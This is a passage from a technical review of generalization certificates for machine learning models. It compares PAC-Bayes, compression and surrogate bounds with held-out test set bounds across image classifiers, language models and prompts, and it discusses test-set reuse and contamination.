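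On CIFAR10, García-Pérez and colleagues got certificates of 74% to 76% error for networks with four or five layers and between about 10,000 and 316,000 parameters. They describe these as the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks on this dataset. That claim can only apply to data-free priors, because Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had already reached 17% with learned priors. The certificates are below the 90% error of guessing, but the networks misclassified about 58% to 60% of the training images. Larger networks ended with a KL of zero, so their posteriors were the same as their priors and they had learned nothing from training.

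Results with learned priors have continued to improve. *Bound to Disagree* reports randomized networks with a test error of 0.8% and a certificate of 2.3% on digits, and a test error of 11.3% and a certificate of 14.0% on CIFAR10. The CIFAR10 prior came from a ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, trained on 60% or 70% of the data, and the final KL was only 1.6. A more accurate network in the same experiments had a test error of 5.8%, but its certificate, which depends on how often it disagrees with the randomized network, was 28.1%.

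A PAC-Bayes bound with a small KL is still loose when there are few examples. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) certifies recipes for deciding how much computation a language model uses on a problem. With a uniform prior over four recipes, the KL is at most ln 4, or about 1.4, but a pilot run with 96 examples and an error rate of 2.1% gave a certified upper bound of 21.9%. Certifying a 2% error rate to within a factor of two takes 4,076 examples.

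Some researchers now avoid the penalty for moving the weights. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) builds a nearest-neighbour classifier on a network's internal representations and measures its error on held-out data. It then uses that error, the agreement between the two classifiers, and a measure of stability to certify the original network. The certificate does not include a measure of complexity in weight space, so its tightness depends on the quality of the representations and on the held-out data.

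## Certificates from training data compared with a held-out test set

The lowest PAC-Bayes certificates for digit-classification networks rely on a learned prior, and the examples used to compute the bound could also serve as an ordinary test set for that prior. One can therefore compute both certificates from the same data, and for most published networks the test set bound is lower. The two bounds are closer when there are only a few dozen examples, and the test set bound no longer applies once people have used the test set to build or choose the model.

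### What each certificate costs

A test set bound requires labelled examples that can't be used for training. Picard-Weibel and colleagues say people usually hold back 10% to 35% of their data for testing. This matters little when labelled examples are plentiful. But certifying an error rate of at most 1% at 95% confidence takes about 300 test examples with no errors, so a hospital with 400 labelled scans would have only about 100 left for training.

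A training-set bound adds a complexity term instead of holding out examples, so the model can learn from all the data. In Guan and colleagues' version of the learner and verifier exchange for these bounds, the learner must give the verifier a prior, which specifies which models to favour, before the verifier draws the data.

Self-certified learning aims to avoid both drawbacks. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues define it as using all available data both to learn a predictor and to certify it tightly. They also want the certificate to replace the validation set, the extra held-out data used to choose training settings.

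Current methods only partly achieve this, because a low certificate usually needs a prior learned from some of the data, and only the remaining examples count towards the bound. In *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of this split on six datasets. One was Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails to be classified as spam or legitimate. They set aside 920 to measure test error and trained the posterior on all of the other 3,681.

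| Share of training emails used for the prior | Test error, randomized network | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.6% | 48.5% |
| 10% | 15.3% | 21.3% |
| 25% | 13.3% | 19.7% |
| 50% | 6.5% | 12.7% |
| 75% | 5.6% | 14.4% |
| 90% | 6.2% | 18.2% |

Beyond 50%, the certificate rises even though the network is about as accurate or better, because fewer emails remain to compute it. At 90%, only 368 remain.

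A network trained in the ordinary way on the same emails had a test error of 4.5%. If the 920 test emails played no part in choosing that network, the Chernoff form of the test set bound puts its true error rate at no more than 6.5%, with the same 96.5% confidence as the PAC-Bayes certificates. This bound is about half the best certificate in the table, and it applies to a more accurate network. The PAC-Bayes method could also have used those 920 emails, but a quarter more data would probably not have halved its certificate.

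### Thirty examples

Foong and colleagues studied how low each kind of bound can go with only 30 to 60 examples. They generated tasks in which each input is a single number and the label depends on whether a random smooth curve is above or below zero at that point.

Some learning algorithms might suit one bound better than another, so the researchers trained a separate algorithm for each bound. Each algorithm was a neural network that takes in a whole dataset and returns a distribution over classifiers. They tuned each network on 80,000 practice tasks to minimize either its average test error or its average PAC-Bayes bound, then computed the bounds on 1,024 new tasks at 90% confidence. They varied the share of examples used to train the classifier, or to learn the prior, from 0% to 80%.

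The best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly lower than every Chernoff test set bound. The lowest bound was the binomial tail test set bound, with 40% of the examples used for training and 60% for testing. With 30 examples, that means learning from 12 and testing on 18, while the PAC-Bayes posterior can learn from all 30. At this split, the test set learner had roughly twice the risk of the PAC-Bayes learner, so anyone who chose between the two methods by their bounds would have chosen the worse predictor.

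With so few examples, the exact form of a bound matters. If a classifier makes one error on 18 examples, the binomial tail gives an upper limit of 20% at 90% confidence, and the Chernoff form gives 24%. The PAC-Bayes-kl theorem gives 35%, even with a KL divergence of zero. The increase from 24% to 35% comes entirely from the factor 2√n inside the theorem's logarithm.

Foong and colleagues proved that a broad family of PAC-Bayes bounds, including the kl and Catoni bounds, cannot do better on average than the kl bound without that factor. When the posterior equals the prior, removing the factor leaves the Chernoff bound, so no bound in this family can match the binomial tail in that case. Nobody has shown whether the factor can always be dropped. Guan and colleagues drop it for a finite collection of classifiers with equal prior weights, which recovers Langford's Occam's razor bound.

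These experiments show what is possible with thousands of related practice tasks, which people with one small dataset rarely have. Foong and colleagues also warn that results on one-dimensional inputs may not hold for realistic data.

### Real datasets cut to a few dozen examples

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about PAC-Bayes in *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*. They used Spambase and three other real datasets, the largest with 11,183 examples, and randomly removed up to 98% of the data. They trained a PAC-Bayes network on all the remaining data. For comparison, they trained an ordinary network on 90% of it and used the other 10% to compute binomial and Chernoff bounds.

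On the full datasets, the PAC-Bayes and test set approaches gave similar certificates. When at least 75% of the data were removed, the PAC-Bayes certificates were clearly lower than both test set bounds. In the most extreme cases, the test set bounds on the two smallest datasets, Spambase and Bioresponse, were between 70% and 80%, while the PAC-Bayes certificates stayed below 20% and 50%, respectively. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues concluded that self-certified learning works when data are scarce.

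The 10% test share explains much of this difference. Removing 98% of Spambase leaves 92 emails, of which nine are held out for testing. Even a classifier that makes no errors on those nine gets a binomial bound of 31%. If half of the emails were held out instead, five errors on 46 would give a bound of 23%. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues acknowledge that the test share could affect their results, although they saw a similar pattern with a 20% share. In Foong and colleagues' experiment, holding out 60% of the data gave the best test set bound.

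The PAC-Bayes figure for Spambase is also surprisingly low. The priors used at least half of the data, which leaves at most 46 emails for the bound. With 46 emails, the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem gives a bound of 12.8% for a network with no errors and a KL of zero, and the bound stays below 20% only if the network misclassifies no more than about one of them. In the experiment with different splits, a prior trained on about 370 emails still misclassified 18% of the test emails. It is hard to see how a network could do so much better after learning from an eighth as many emails, so this result needs replication.

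Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Foong and colleagues to the different datasets and training methods. The difference in the share of data held out for testing probably matters at least as much. Neither experiment compared a well-chosen test split with PAC-Bayes on small real datasets, the comparison someone with 92 labelled emails would want.

### Testing the prior instead

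Picard-Weibel and colleagues made the most direct comparison on larger datasets. They took 14 PAC-Bayes certificates with learned priors, published by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, and asked what would have happened if training had stopped at the prior. The network at the centre of the prior is an ordinary network with fixed weights, and the examples reserved for the PAC-Bayes bound can serve as its test set. In 13 of the 14 cases, the Chernoff test bound on this network was lower than the PAC-Bayes certificate. For the convolutional digit network, the test bound was 1.20% and the certificate was 1.55%.

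The last column below corrects two details of the calculation. Picard-Weibel and colleagues assumed that 30,000 or 18,000 CIFAR10 images were available for the bound, which would be right for a training set of 60,000. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images, and Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reserved 25,000 or 15,000 of them for the bound. The comparison also uses a prior error of 15.78% for one 13-layer network, but the original result is 15.87%.

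| Data and network | Share of data used for the prior | PAC-Bayes certificate | Test bound, published | Test bound, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 50% | 14.0% | 9.4% | unchanged |
| Electricity | 50% | 22.3% | 22.9% | unchanged |
| Digits, convolutional | 50% | 1.55% | 1.20% | unchanged |
| CIFAR10, 9 layers | 50% | 29.0% | 25.8% | 25.9% |
| CIFAR10, 9 layers | 70% | 23.8% | 22.5% | 22.6% |
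| CIFAR10, 13 layers | 50% | 21.3% | 19.7% | 19.8% |
| CIFAR10, 13 layers | 70% | 17.6% | 16.5% | 16.7% |
| CIFAR10, 15 layers | 50% | 19.5% | 17.4% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR10, 15 layers | 70% | 16.7% | 15.6% | 15.7% |

The corrections raise the test bounds by less than 0.2 points. The test bounds are still lower in all six CIFAR10 cases, by 0.9 to 3.1 points.

The comparison has two other weaknesses. First, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues did not publish the prior's error on the reserved examples, so Picard-Weibel and colleagues used its error on the official test set instead. Both errors estimate the same risk, so this adds some noise but should not favour either bound. Second, neither figure appears to include the correction for choosing the training settings by certificate. Correcting for a thousand combinations of settings raises the test bound on the digit network to about 1.3%, still below the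 corrected PAC-Bayes certificate of about 1.7%.

The test bound has an advantage here because the posterior learns so little. With 30,000 reserved digits, the numerator of the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem is at least 9.5 even if the posterior equals the prior, while the numerator of the Chernoff bound is 3.4. To match the test bound of 1.20%, the posterior would need an error of about 0.94% on the reserved digits with no increase in KL. The prior's test error was 1.04%, so the posterior would have to remove about a tenth of the prior's errors.

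The one exception, Electricity, is a two-class task with about 45,000 examples, and it fits this explanation. The prior's central network misclassified 22.1% of the test examples and the randomized posterior 21.4%, enough of an improvement to outweigh the larger numerator. In the same experiments, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also trained priors using a small validation set to choose when to stop. This lowered the prior's error on Electricity to 20.5%, which gives a test bound of 21.3%, compared with a PAC-Bayes certificate of 22.1%. For the fully connected digit network in that version, the two are nearly equal, with a test bound of about 3.05% and a certificate of 3.0%.

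Foong and colleagues report that Dziugaite and her co-authors acknowledged in 2021 that a test set would have given tighter bounds than their learned PAC-Bayes priors did. Langford had found the same in 2005 on datasets of about 145 examples.

### What certificates from training data can still offer

A test bound on the prior certifies a network that learned from only part of the data. Someone who wants the most accurate model may prefer the posterior, which learned from all of it. For the nine-layer CIFAR10 network with a prior trained on half of the data, the prior's test error was 25.2%, and the posterior trained with the lambda objective had a test error of 23.1%. But this training moved the posterior far enough from the prior to raise the certificate to 37.3%, 11 points above the test bound on the prior.

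A test set can take much less than half of the data. With ordinary training on nearly all 50,000 training images, the same nine-layer network had a test error of 19.5%. The Chernoff bound from the 10,000 official test images is 20.5%. This bound is lower than any certificate for the nine-layer network in the table, and the ordinarily trained network is also more accurate than any of its PAC-Bayes versions.

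A PAC-Bayes bound can be much lower than the prior's test error and still be looser than a bound from testing the learned classifier on held-out data. The bound falls well below the prior's error when the posterior is much more accurate than the prior but close to it in KL divergence. Picard-Weibel and colleagues give an example with two classifiers, one that makes no errors on 500 examples and one that gets half of them wrong. A prior that weights them equally has an average error of 25%, while Catoni's bound certifies that the posterior's error is at most 6.2%. Using 250 examples to choose the better classifier and the other 250 to test it gives a bound of about 1.2%.

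Kim, Gouk and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable*, exploit the same idea on large networks. Model merging combines several trained networks of the same shape by taking a weighted sum of their parameters:

merged parameters = α₁ · θ₁ + α₂ · θ₂ + … + α_k · θ_k.

The θs stay fixed, and the new task determines only the coefficients α. The KL divergence then depends on only a few coefficients, however large the networks are. Kim and colleagues use a prior that gives every network the same average weight. Where the standard merging methods produce vacuous bounds, they search for coefficients that minimize the bound directly. They report non-vacuous certificates from as few as 100 examples, including some for Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters.

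They argue that splitting such a small dataset is impractical because both the training and test sets would be too small, but the split may work better than they suggest. With 100 examples, a training error of 10% and a KL divergence of zero, their bound is about 25.5% at 95% confidence. Training on 50 examples and making seven errors on the other 50 gives a bound of about 24.7%. Holding out half the data would therefore give a slightly lower bound even if it raised the error from 10% to 14%, and the error may rise by less than that for a method that learns only a few coefficients.

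Sample compression, an older alternative to PAC-Bayes, applies when one can reconstruct an algorithm's final model from a small subset of the training examples. The other examples then resemble a test set, except that the algorithm chose which ones to leave out, so the bound must cover every possible choice. If a model depends on 10 of 1,000 examples and makes no errors on the other 990, a simple union bound over all subsets of 10 bounds the error rate at 5.6% with 95% confidence, compared with 0.3% for a real test set of 990 examples.

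Preferent schemes, in which removing examples outside the chosen subset does not change the choice, have sharper bounds. *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight* (2026) constructs a data distribution and a scheme that attain the best known bound, so no one can lower that bound for all preferent schemes at once. The paper also describes a method, P2L, that can turn any learning algorithm into a preferent scheme.

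Training-set certificates can also help with choosing settings. In more than 600 training runs on a tenth of the digit data, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found that networks with lower certificates generally had lower test errors, so they chose settings by certificate and didn't need a validation set. They calculate that correcting for a choice among 42 million combinations of settings would add at most ln(42,000,000)/30,000, or about 0.0006, to the right-hand side of the theorem. They call the effect insignificant, but it would raise the convolutional digit network's certificate from 1.55% to about 1.8%.

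### Choosing models by their test scores

The same correction applies to a test set. Suppose someone tests 1,000 digit classifiers on the same 10,000 images and keeps the best one, which makes 150 errors. If all 1,000 were fixed before testing, dividing δ among them raises the Chernoff bound from 1.8% to 2.1%. With a million classifiers, the bound would be 2.3%.

Usually, however, developers look at a score and then decide what to try next. Suppose they learn only whether each new model beats the best one so far. After 1,000 tests, the answers could have led them to any of 2^1,000 final models, and the union bound has to cover them all. The bound for a classifier with 150 errors is about 11%. If improvements are rare, with at most 20 in 1,000 tests, there are only about 3 × 10⁴¹ possible sequences of answers, and the bound falls to 3.9%.

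Much simpler feedback can also do real harm. In *The Reusable Holdout* (2015), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples with random labels, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. Each example had 10,000 attributes. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It was right on about 63% of the holdout examples. Each correlation was tiny and due to chance, but the analyst had used the holdout labels to select the attributes, and combining 500 of them raised accuracy on that set. An ordinary test set bound would have certified this classifier as better than guessing.

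Their remedy is Thresholdout, an algorithm through which the analyst queries the holdout set. It returns a model's training score if that is close to the holdout score, and otherwise returns the holdout score with random noise added. This limits how much any single holdout example can affect the answers, which is the same differential privacy condition that Dziugaite and Roy used for their prior. Only queries on which the two scores differ count against a limited budget, so the analyst can safely make many more. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy close to 50%.

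In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues examined how much reuse had damaged two well-known test sets, CIFAR10 and ImageNet. They collected new test images for each, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and tested a wide range of published classifiers on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

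The models' ranking stayed almost the same on the new images, and each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If years of selection on the old test sets had caused the drops, the newest models should have lost much of their lead. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that reuse was not the main cause. Still, a drop of 11 points is far outside the margin of any test set bound for ImageNet, even though the new images came from a distribution meant to be the same.

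### Test items in the training data

Reusing a test set reveals information about it through scores. Contamination is more direct, because the test items themselves end up in the training data. Language models are particularly at risk because they train on large amounts of text from the internet, where many test questions and their answers are public.

Correcting for the number of models tested does not fix the bias from memorized test questions. Suppose a model has memorized half of a test set and gets 20% of new questions wrong. It will get about 10% of the test questions wrong. With 10,000 questions, the Chernoff bound on its error rate at 95% confidence would be about 10.8%, little more than half the true rate. A larger test set with the same share of memorized questions would bring the bound closer to 10%, even though the true rate is 20%.

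Researchers have found clear signs that language models have memorized parts of widely used tests. For *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Mingqi Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The model completed the rest of the question exactly in 54.6% of cases, but in none for a set of problems that appeared after its release. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. It had found that leading models from several companies could reproduce the original solutions or other details of some tasks.

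Contamination can also invalidate PAC-Bayes certificates. A prior built from pretrained networks is not independent of the examples used to compute the bound if those examples were in the pretraining data. Kim and colleagues' certificates therefore hold only if none of the merged networks had already been trained on the 100 examples. Using examples collected after pretraining ended avoids the problem for both kinds of certificate.

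## Bounds for large models: compression, surrogates and language models

Kim and colleagues could certify a merged language model from 100 examples because those examples determined only a few coefficients. Compression bounds extend this idea to whole networks. Their complexity term is the number of bits needed to describe the network, so a network with millions of weights can still have a low bound if its description is short. Researchers usually have to simplify the network to make the description short enough, and the guarantee then covers only the simplified version. Much of the work since 2024 has been on certifying the model that people actually use.

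### Code length as a measure of complexity

Before looking at the data, we choose a code, which is a rule that turns strings of bits into networks. There are 2^ℓ strings of ℓ bits, so a network with an ℓ-bit description is one of at most 2^ℓ candidates. In the union bound, ln N is then at most ℓ · ln 2, so each bit of description adds about 0.69 to the numerator.

Training may return networks whose descriptions differ in length. To cover them all, give each network h a share 2^(−ℓ(h)) of δ, where ℓ(h) is the length of its description. These shares add up to at most 1, provided that no description is the beginning of another. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network that the code can describe then satisfies

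generalization gap ≤ √( (ℓ(h) · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

This is the union bound with unequal shares given by P(h) = 2^(−ℓ(h)). It is also a PAC-Bayes bound. As Wilson points out, it can cover a single network with fixed weights, because every describable network has a positive prior probability.

The bound does not depend on how the network was trained. With 55,000 digit images, however, it guarantees a gap below 10 percentage points only if the network's description is at most 1,580 bits, or about 200 bytes. Dziugaite and Roy's network with 471,000 parameters takes up 1.9 million bytes at 32 bits per weight.

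### Compressed image classifiers

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, shortened the descriptions with pruning and quantization, which engineers already used to fit networks onto phones. Pruning sets most of the weights to zero, and quantization rounds the others to a short list of values. The description then consists of the positions of the nonzero weights, the list of values, and an index into the list for each nonzero weight.

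For digits, they took a small convolutional network with 431,000 weights, kept 1.5% of them and rounded each to one of 16 values, which reduced the network to 8.1 KiB. Adding a little noise to these weights hardly affects the predictions, so many nearby sets of weights would have worked equally well. Taking this into account saves 1.9 KiB, but the bound then covers a randomized network that adds fresh noise before each prediction. The remaining 6.2 KiB is about 51,000 bits. Multiplying by ln 2 and dividing by the 60,000 training images gives 0.59. Even with no training errors, the bound would be 1 − e^(−0.59), or 44.6%, and the published bound is 46%.

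The ImageNet experiment used a version of MobileNet, a network designed for phones, and about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. Pruning removed 67% of the network's parameters, and the pruned network misclassified 40% of the validation images. After quantization and the allowance for noise, its effective size was 350 KiB, or 1.55 nats per training image. The noisy network misclassified 35% of the training images. The bound on its test error is roughly the largest p for which kl(0.35, p) is at most 1.55, which gives the published 96.5%.

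Random guessing would be wrong 99.9% of the time, so this bound is non-vacuous even by the stricter definition. But it guarantees only that the network is right on at least 3.5% of new images, when it is actually right on about 60%. Zhou and colleagues call their bounds far from tight. They estimate that if a network with 10% training error and 30% test error could fit into 30 KiB, the same calculation would bound its test error at about 32%.

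Code length does reflect memorization. Zhou and colleagues proved that a learning algorithm that overfits produces networks with long descriptions on average, because the networks retain information about which examples they were trained on. They also trained a 56-layer network on CIFAR10 with varying fractions of random labels. Removing half the weights caused essentially no loss of training accuracy in any version, even with completely random labels. With further pruning, training accuracy fell faster in the versions trained with more random labels.

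### Shorter descriptions

In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022), Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained tighter bounds than anyone had before. They restricted training to a small subspace of the weights. Training adjusts only a short vector, which a fixed random matrix converts into changes to the weights across the whole network. Anyone can regenerate the matrix from a seed chosen in advance, so only the short vector, with its entries rounded, adds to the length of the model's description.

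They also replaced the hand-made code with Solomonoff's universal prior, which gives a network a probability proportional to 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Nobody can compute K, but any compressed file of the network gives an upper limit on it. A file of C bits adds at most C · ln 2 + 2 · ln C to the numerator, where the second term accounts for encoding the file's length.

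*Bound to Disagree* applies a later version of this method after pretraining on part of the data. For CIFAR10, it trains an 18-layer network on half of the training images, then learns a compressed correction of about 30 bytes from the other half. The resulting network has a test error of 15.0% and a certificate of 20.2%. For digits, the figures are 0.9% and 2.5%.

A slack of 5 points is a large improvement on 56, but almost all of the improvement came from the pretraining. Even after an extensive search, the lowest bounds on CIFAR10 came from corrections that improved the pretrained network only marginally, if at all. An ordinary test set would therefore give a tighter bound, as with learned PAC-Bayes priors. About 18,000 images remained for the bound, and an error of 15% on that many fresh images gives a test set bound of 15.8% at the same 99% confidence. The method also loses considerable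 accuracy, since an ordinarily trained network of the same type had a test error of 5.8%.

### Bounded losses and the choice of unit for language models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss on a token, measured in bits, is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Guessing uniformly among the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token. A trained model can do much worse on a particular token if it gives that token a probability close to zero. The loss therefore has no upper limit, so Hoeffding's inequality, which requires a bounded loss, does not apply.

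In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2024), Lotfi and colleagues solved this problem by mixing the model's prediction p with a uniform guess over the V tokens in the vocabulary:

smoothed probability = (1 − α) · p + α/V.

The loss then cannot exceed log₂(V/α). With α = 0.5, the limit for GPT-2 is 16.6 bits, and the smoothing adds at most one bit to the loss on any token.

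Another difficulty is deciding what counts as one example. Tokens in the same document depend on each other, so documents or separately sampled passages fit the i.i.d. assumption better. But counting these instead of tokens makes n small compared with the size of the model. For example, a model might be stored at 4 bits per parameter and trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computation. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the model's description length is about 139 nats per document, and the bound allows a gap of more than eight times the range of the loss.

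Lotfi and colleagues therefore had to compress the model much more. They used SubLoRA, which applies the subspace method to low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that engineers often use to adjust a large model. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) reports that compression on this scale substantially degrades the language model.

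In a second paper in 2024, Lotfi and colleagues counted tokens instead. This requires a different form of Hoeffding's inequality, which compares the loss on each token with its expected value given the text before it. These differences average zero whatever came earlier, so the inequality holds without independence. In the example above, counting tokens makes n 1,000 times as large, so the description contributes 0.139 per token and the allowed gap is √(0.139/2), or 26% of the range of the loss. For GPT-2's vocabulary and α = 0.5, that is 4.1 bits.

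Much milder compression is then enough, and the second paper obtained non-vacuous bounds for quantized or otherwise compressed versions of GPT-2 and the larger LLaMA2. But counting tokens also means that the bound limits the expected loss on the next token averaged over the contexts in the training text, not the loss on new documents.

The 26% does not depend on the size of the model as long as the amount of training text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so a larger model doesn't need a looser bound. Wilson reports that recent bounds even become tighter as models grow. This can happen only if larger models need fewer bits per parameter or their losses vary less from token to token.

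### A bound slightly better than guessing

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal wanted to certify a language model without compressing its weights, so they used a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that approximates the model's internal state at one layer by combining a few features from a large dictionary. Replacing the original state with this approximation gives a proxy model. They froze both networks, used one set of text to find which features occur, and computed the bound on 70,000 other passages of 32 tokens each. The complexity term is based on the number of ways to choose a set of features of that size from the dictionary.

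For GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, the measured loss was 7.37 bits and the bound was 14.84, compared with 15.62 for guessing uniformly. The bound is non-vacuous, but it certifies less than a tenth of the model's improvement over guessing. The measured loss corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 1 in 165 (as a geometric average), the bound to about 1 in 29,000, and guessing to 1 in 50,257. Someone who knew only the bound could not tell GPT-2 from a model that had learned little more than which tokens are common.

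A second run split the bound into its parts, shown here in bits per token alongside those for Gemma-2B, a model with two billion parameters.

| Part of the bound | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured loss of the proxy | 7.35 | 6.39 |
| Difference between the model and the proxy | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Features missing from the chosen set | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Complexity term | 6.96 | 6.49 |
| Sampling error | about 0.1 | about 0.1 |
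| Bound | 14.86 | 13.60 |
| Loss of a uniform guess | 15.62 | 17.97 |

Almost all of the slack comes from the complexity term, and most of that term comes from a crude count of the possible feature subsets. GPT-2's text used 24,390 of the dictionary's 24,576 features. There are as many ways to choose 24,390 features as to leave out 186, and the logarithm of that number is about 1,090. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal use a standard approximation that works well for small subsets but puts the logarithm at about 24,600 here. Exact counting would lower the complexity term from 6.96 to about 1.5 bits, and the bound to about 9.4.

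Even this term is avoidable, because the model was not trained on the 70,000 passages. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the frozen model gives a tighter bound. Its margin would be less than 0.1 bits. They prefer their own bound because it links the model's performance to the structure of its internal features. That is a reason to study the bound, but not to use it as a certificate.

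### An attempt to certify unmodified networks

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, Than and Phan (2025) address the harder problem of bounding a large network's test error from its own training data, without compressing or randomizing the network. They divide the input space into K regions and count the training examples in each. Their bound is the training error plus a margin that depends on these counts, K, the training set size n, and the confidence level.

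They computed it for 30 published ImageNet classifiers with up to 645 million parameters, using 200 regions. With their best choice of regions, the certificates ranged from 30.0% to 45.7%. The lowest was for a large Vision Transformer with a training error of 3.5% and a test error of 20.3%. No accuracy is lost, and a gap of under 10 points between the certificate and the test error would be remarkable for a network of this size.

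However, the theorem cannot be correct for trained networks. The margin doesn't depend on the network or on whether the labels are meaningful, so with the best regions it adds the same 26.5 points to every training error. Zhang and colleagues' Inception network fitted 95.2% of its random ImageNet labels, so the theorem would bound its error at about 31%, but its error on new random labels is 99.9%.

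The proof goes wrong when it treats the trained network as fixed and the training examples in each region as independent draws, even though the network was trained to fit those examples. This step is valid for a network fixed beforehand, but an ordinary test set bound also works for such a network. All 30 certificates lie above the reported test errors, but adding 26.5 points to the training error of any reasonably good classifier would probably also give a number above its test error.

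Than and Phan discuss a part of the margin that does not shrink as the number of examples, n, grows. This part depends on how concentrated the data are in a few regions, and with 200 regions and their confidence settings, it is at least 9 points. It shrinks only if the number of regions, K, also grows, but more regions increase the other part of the margin. They suggest making K proportional to √n as a compromise. The margin then falls as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

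Their best regions came from clustering the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which also have labels. If these images played no part in choosing the Vision Transformer, its 20.3% error on them gives a test set bound of 20.8%. *Bound to Disagree* also computed the region-based bound on smaller datasets and got 87% for digits and 91% for CIFAR10, about the same error as random guessing.

### Certifying a network through a surrogate

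*Bound to Disagree* gives a sound way to certify an unmodified network. Suppose f is the network people want to use, and h is a surrogate, a simpler model that already has a good bound. Whenever f is wrong, either h is wrong too or the two give different answers. Therefore

risk of f ≤ risk of h + probability that f and h disagree.

Measuring disagreement requires no labels. One runs both models on fresh inputs, counts the inputs on which their answers differ and applies the binomial tail bound to that count. The bound does not depend on the complexity of f, so f can have any architecture and any training method.

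The target networks in the experiments were a convolutional network for digits, with a test error of 0.50%, and an 18-layer network for CIFAR10, with a test error of 5.84%. After setting aside validation data, the researchers held out 20% of the remaining training data to measure disagreement. The certificates below cover the target networks themselves and, according to the paper, hold with 99% confidence.

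| How the surrogate gets its own bound | Digits | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a random subset and testing on the rest | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Model compression | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Sample compression with P2L | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.8% | 28.1% |

These are far below the norm-based bound for the same networks, which was over 300 million percent for digits. Only setting data aside can reduce the user's accuracy. But the slack on CIFAR10 is at least 11 points, and much of it is unavoidable. If h is less accurate than f, the two must disagree at least as often as the difference between their risks. The certificate is therefore at least the risk of h plus that difference, so it can be low only if the surrogate is nearly as accurate as the target. For the compressed surrogate, which has a test error of 15.0%, this minimum is already about 24%.

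The best surrogate in the table gets its bound from a plain test. If the roughly 9,000 CIFAR10 images used to measure disagreement also had labels, testing the target directly would give a bound of about 6.6%. The surrogate method is more attractive when fresh inputs are plentiful but labels are expensive, as with medical scans that only a specialist can read.

The researchers also applied the surrogate method to two language models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. Here they trained the surrogates to imitate the target on unlabelled reviews as well as to fit the labelled ones. Each surrogate then depends on both datasets, so its description length enters the bound twice. For DistilBERT, a small language model, the test loss was 0.012 and the certificate was 0.059, where the loss cannot exceed 0.18. For GPT-2, the loss was 0.010 and the certificate was 0.152. Both adapters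 had descriptions of about 2 KB, but GPT-2's surrogate was much less accurate.

The inequality can also limit how much a model's error increases when the model is modified, even if neither version has a useful bound of its own. The researchers reduced both review classifiers to 4 bits per weight and certified that each compressed version disagrees with its original on only about 2% of reviews. Someone who has tested the original therefore knows that the compressed version's error rate is at most about 2 percentage points higher on the same kind of data.

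### Prompts as short programs

People often adapt a language model to a task by writing a prompt, without changing any weights. If the model was fixed beforehand, the prompt is the only part that depends on the task's data, and it is short. The language model can also supply the prior, since it assigns every possible prompt a probability P. The KL for a chosen prompt is then ln(1/P). Victor Akinwande and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 and obtained bounds that were often within a few percentage points of the test error, but they had thousands of labelled examples.

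*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* tried it with 150 to 300 examples, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to decide whether online comments contain hate speech. To make suitable prompts more probable, the researchers first gave the prior model an introductory statement that a prompt for detecting hate speech would follow. They then searched automatically for the prompt with the lowest bound at 90% confidence.

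When the search optimized the bound, it returned the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which had a KL of 17.4 nats, or about 25 bits. Its training error was 13.1%, its test error was 11.2% and its bound was 46.8%. When the search optimized training accuracy alone, it returned a long prompt that listed race, religion and other characteristics. This prompt had a lower training error, 8.7%, but a higher test error, 14.1%, and its KL of 83 nats raised the bound to 163%. Optimizing the bound did not reduce accuracy here and may have improved it, although the confidence intervals for the test errors overlap.

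A certificate of 46.8% is only slightly better than the 50% error rate of a coin flip, and the researchers say it may be too high to be useful. For prompts written by hand before seeing the examples, the complexity term is unnecessary. One such prompt made errors on 20% of the examples, but its bound was 82% even after an adjustment to the largest sample size. The Chernoff test set bound for the same error rate on 160 examples is about 27%.

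### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

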